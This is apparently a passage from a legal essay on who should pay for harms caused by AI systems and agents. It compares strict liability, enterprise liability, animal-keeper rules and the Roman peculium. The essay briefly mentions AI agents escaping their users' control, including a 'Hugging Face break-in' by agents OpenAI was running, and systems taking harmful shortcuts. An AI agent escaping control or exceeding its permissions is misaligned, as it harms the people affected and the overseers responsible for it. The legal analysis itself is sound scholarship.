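Ayres and Balkin argue that subjective standards exist to protect human liberty, because people who feared a lawsuit over every mistake would keep quiet about things that were true. A program, they say, has no liberty to protect. But a developer can be frightened too. If it had to pay for careless falsehoods about politicians, it might block accurate criticism of them, which would harm its users. They reply that the law does not excuse a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear the speech. That is true, but the concern here is the speech that the subjective standard was meant to protect, which is not malicious.

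In copyright, one proposal would let AI companies claim fair use only if they took reasonable steps against infringement, such as filtering prompts and outputs and responding to copyright owners' requests. Courts would then examine the company's precautions instead of comparing each output with each original.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) addresses the missing state of mind differently, proposing a set of factors for deciding when a particular legal doctrine should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The system would not become a legal person.

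An objective standard can still leave a victim without compensation. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because he had not shown that it was negligent. Under strict liability, OpenAI's care would not have mattered, though Walters would still have had to prove that the statement harmed him.

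### Benefit, insurance and prevention

The case for strict or enterprise liability predates AI. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship at night opened the valves of the dry dock and damaged the dock. The US government had to pay, although nobody had told him to touch the valves and it gained nothing from his act. The court reasoned that an enterprise should pay for accidents characteristic of its activity. This seems fair for a business, since it also keeps the profits.

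Another reason to assign responsibility without control is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Justice Roger Traynor argued this in *Escola v. Coca Cola* (1944), after a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Suppose an AI agent with two million subscribers causes 100 losses a year of £40,000 each. Spreading the £4 million total would cost each subscriber £2 a year, while a single loss could ruin a victim.

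The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for putting the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If subscribers could prevent the 100 losses only by each spending £20 worth of time, prevention would cost £40 million. If the developer could prevent them with a £1 million confirmation feature, it should pay for any losses, because it then has a reason to build the feature. Unlike the other two arguments, this one depends on control, since only someone who can reduce the risk can avoid the loss.

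Enterprise liability would also settle who pays the share of fault that jurors assign to the software. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' cases, about a leaked manuscript, three participants assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. If the deployer had to take on the AI system's share, it would bear 55 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues use that figure as a reference point without committing to the rule.

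### Elephants, horses and escaped agents

The law has long made people pay for what their animals do, even when they did not choose the act and could not stop it. In a 1957 English case, a dog frightened some circus elephants, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge held the circus liable, although he thought the elephant involved was no more dangerous than a cow.

The Animals Act 1971 kept this rule in England. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. For other species, the keeper is generally liable only if they knew about the characteristic that made the animal dangerous. In *Mirvahedy v. Henley* (2003), frightened horses broke out of a field and caused a road accident. Their keepers were held liable even though they had fenced the field properly.

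*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a similar law for AI agents that escape their users' control, but notes that a user whose agent had never misbehaved might not know it was dangerous. That difficulty arises only under the rule about tame animals. An elephant's keeper cannot argue in defence that the elephant had always been gentle, and Parliament could likewise classify types of agent as dangerous. The classification would have to cover an agent's permissions as well as its model, because an agent that can only read files can do much less damage than the same agent with a bank account.

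Under the Act, an animal's owner or possessor is its keeper, and remains so after it escapes until someone else takes it over. Losing control therefore does not end liability. This rule fits the Hugging Face break-in well, since OpenAI owned the agents and was running them. It fits less well when a customer directs an agent that runs on a developer's servers, because either the customer or the developer could be the keeper.

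Roman law limited the liability of masters who let enslaved people trade with a fund called a *peculium*. A master was liable for the whole of any transaction he had ordered, but for others he usually owed no more than the value of the fund. Unlike software, enslaved people were persons, whom the law wrongly treated as property, but a similar cap could work for an agent's trades. A user who gave an agent a £500 budget would owe its trading partners no more than £500 unless the user had approved a larger deal.

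### What payment cannot settle

Making an enterprise pay does not show that anyone committed a crime. Mukherjee and Chang answer that courts can infer a company's state of mind from what it built. A system designed to evade copyright protection would be evidence of intent, and one told to maximise engagement at all costs might be evidence of recklessness. They draw on American cases in which courts treated the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's own. This may justify fining a company, but it is a poor reason to imprison an engineer because, by Ayres and Balkin's own argument, a prosecution puts a human being's liberty back at stake.

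A duty to pay compensation does not settle whether a commander should launch a weapon. A rich state could compensate every victim and keep using the weapon. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm but does not itself stop a system from taking a harmful shortcut.

Ayres and Balkin could reply that objective standards also cover the choice to use AI, so launching an unreasonably risky weapon would already be a breach. Britain goes further with many dangerous wild animals and requires a licence to keep them. Risk is a good reason to ban an inaccurate weapon, but by the same reasoning an autonomous missile that killed fewer civilians than a supervised one would be preferable.

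Authorship is even harder for these schemes, because insuring a picture or profiting from it adds nothing to what is in it. Mukherjee and Chang can answer that the law often decides who owns a work without asking who created it. They compare their presumption to Britain's section 9(3), and American law treats an employer as the author of its employees' work. But they admit that the employment rule has nothing to apply to if no human wrote the work. Their presumption that the orchestrator owns the work needs a separate justification, such as encouraging people to make more works. They also worry that AI could make culture more uniform, which weakens that justification.

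### Which enterprise pays?

Even under enterprise liability, the law must decide which enterprise is liable. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies for the European Commission, considered technologies with two operators. The frontend operator decides to use the technology and benefits from it, while the backend operator defines its features and supports it. According to the report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, strict liability should fall on the one with "more control over the risks of the operation".

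Suppose a bus company runs self-driving buses on another firm's software. If an update makes the buses brake late, the software firm had more control over that risk. If the bus company sends the buses out in snow against the software firm's instructions, the bus company had more control. Neither firm controlled the moment of braking, so control over the risk, rather than over the output, decides the case. Mukherjee and Chang accept this when they propose to allocate losses by control over design and deployment.

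A legislature can avoid even this question by deciding in advance who pays. The American vaccine injury compensation programme gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so nobody has to compare the manufacturers' control. But vaccination is easy to document, and the programme has a table of injuries that it presumes the vaccine caused, while no comparable table exists for AI agents.

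A flat tax on AI subscriptions would also charge careful and careless developers the same. Yao suggests that insurers could give discounts for systems that ask for confirmation and keep good logs. A fund that gave such discounts would have to find out which developers had used the control they had.
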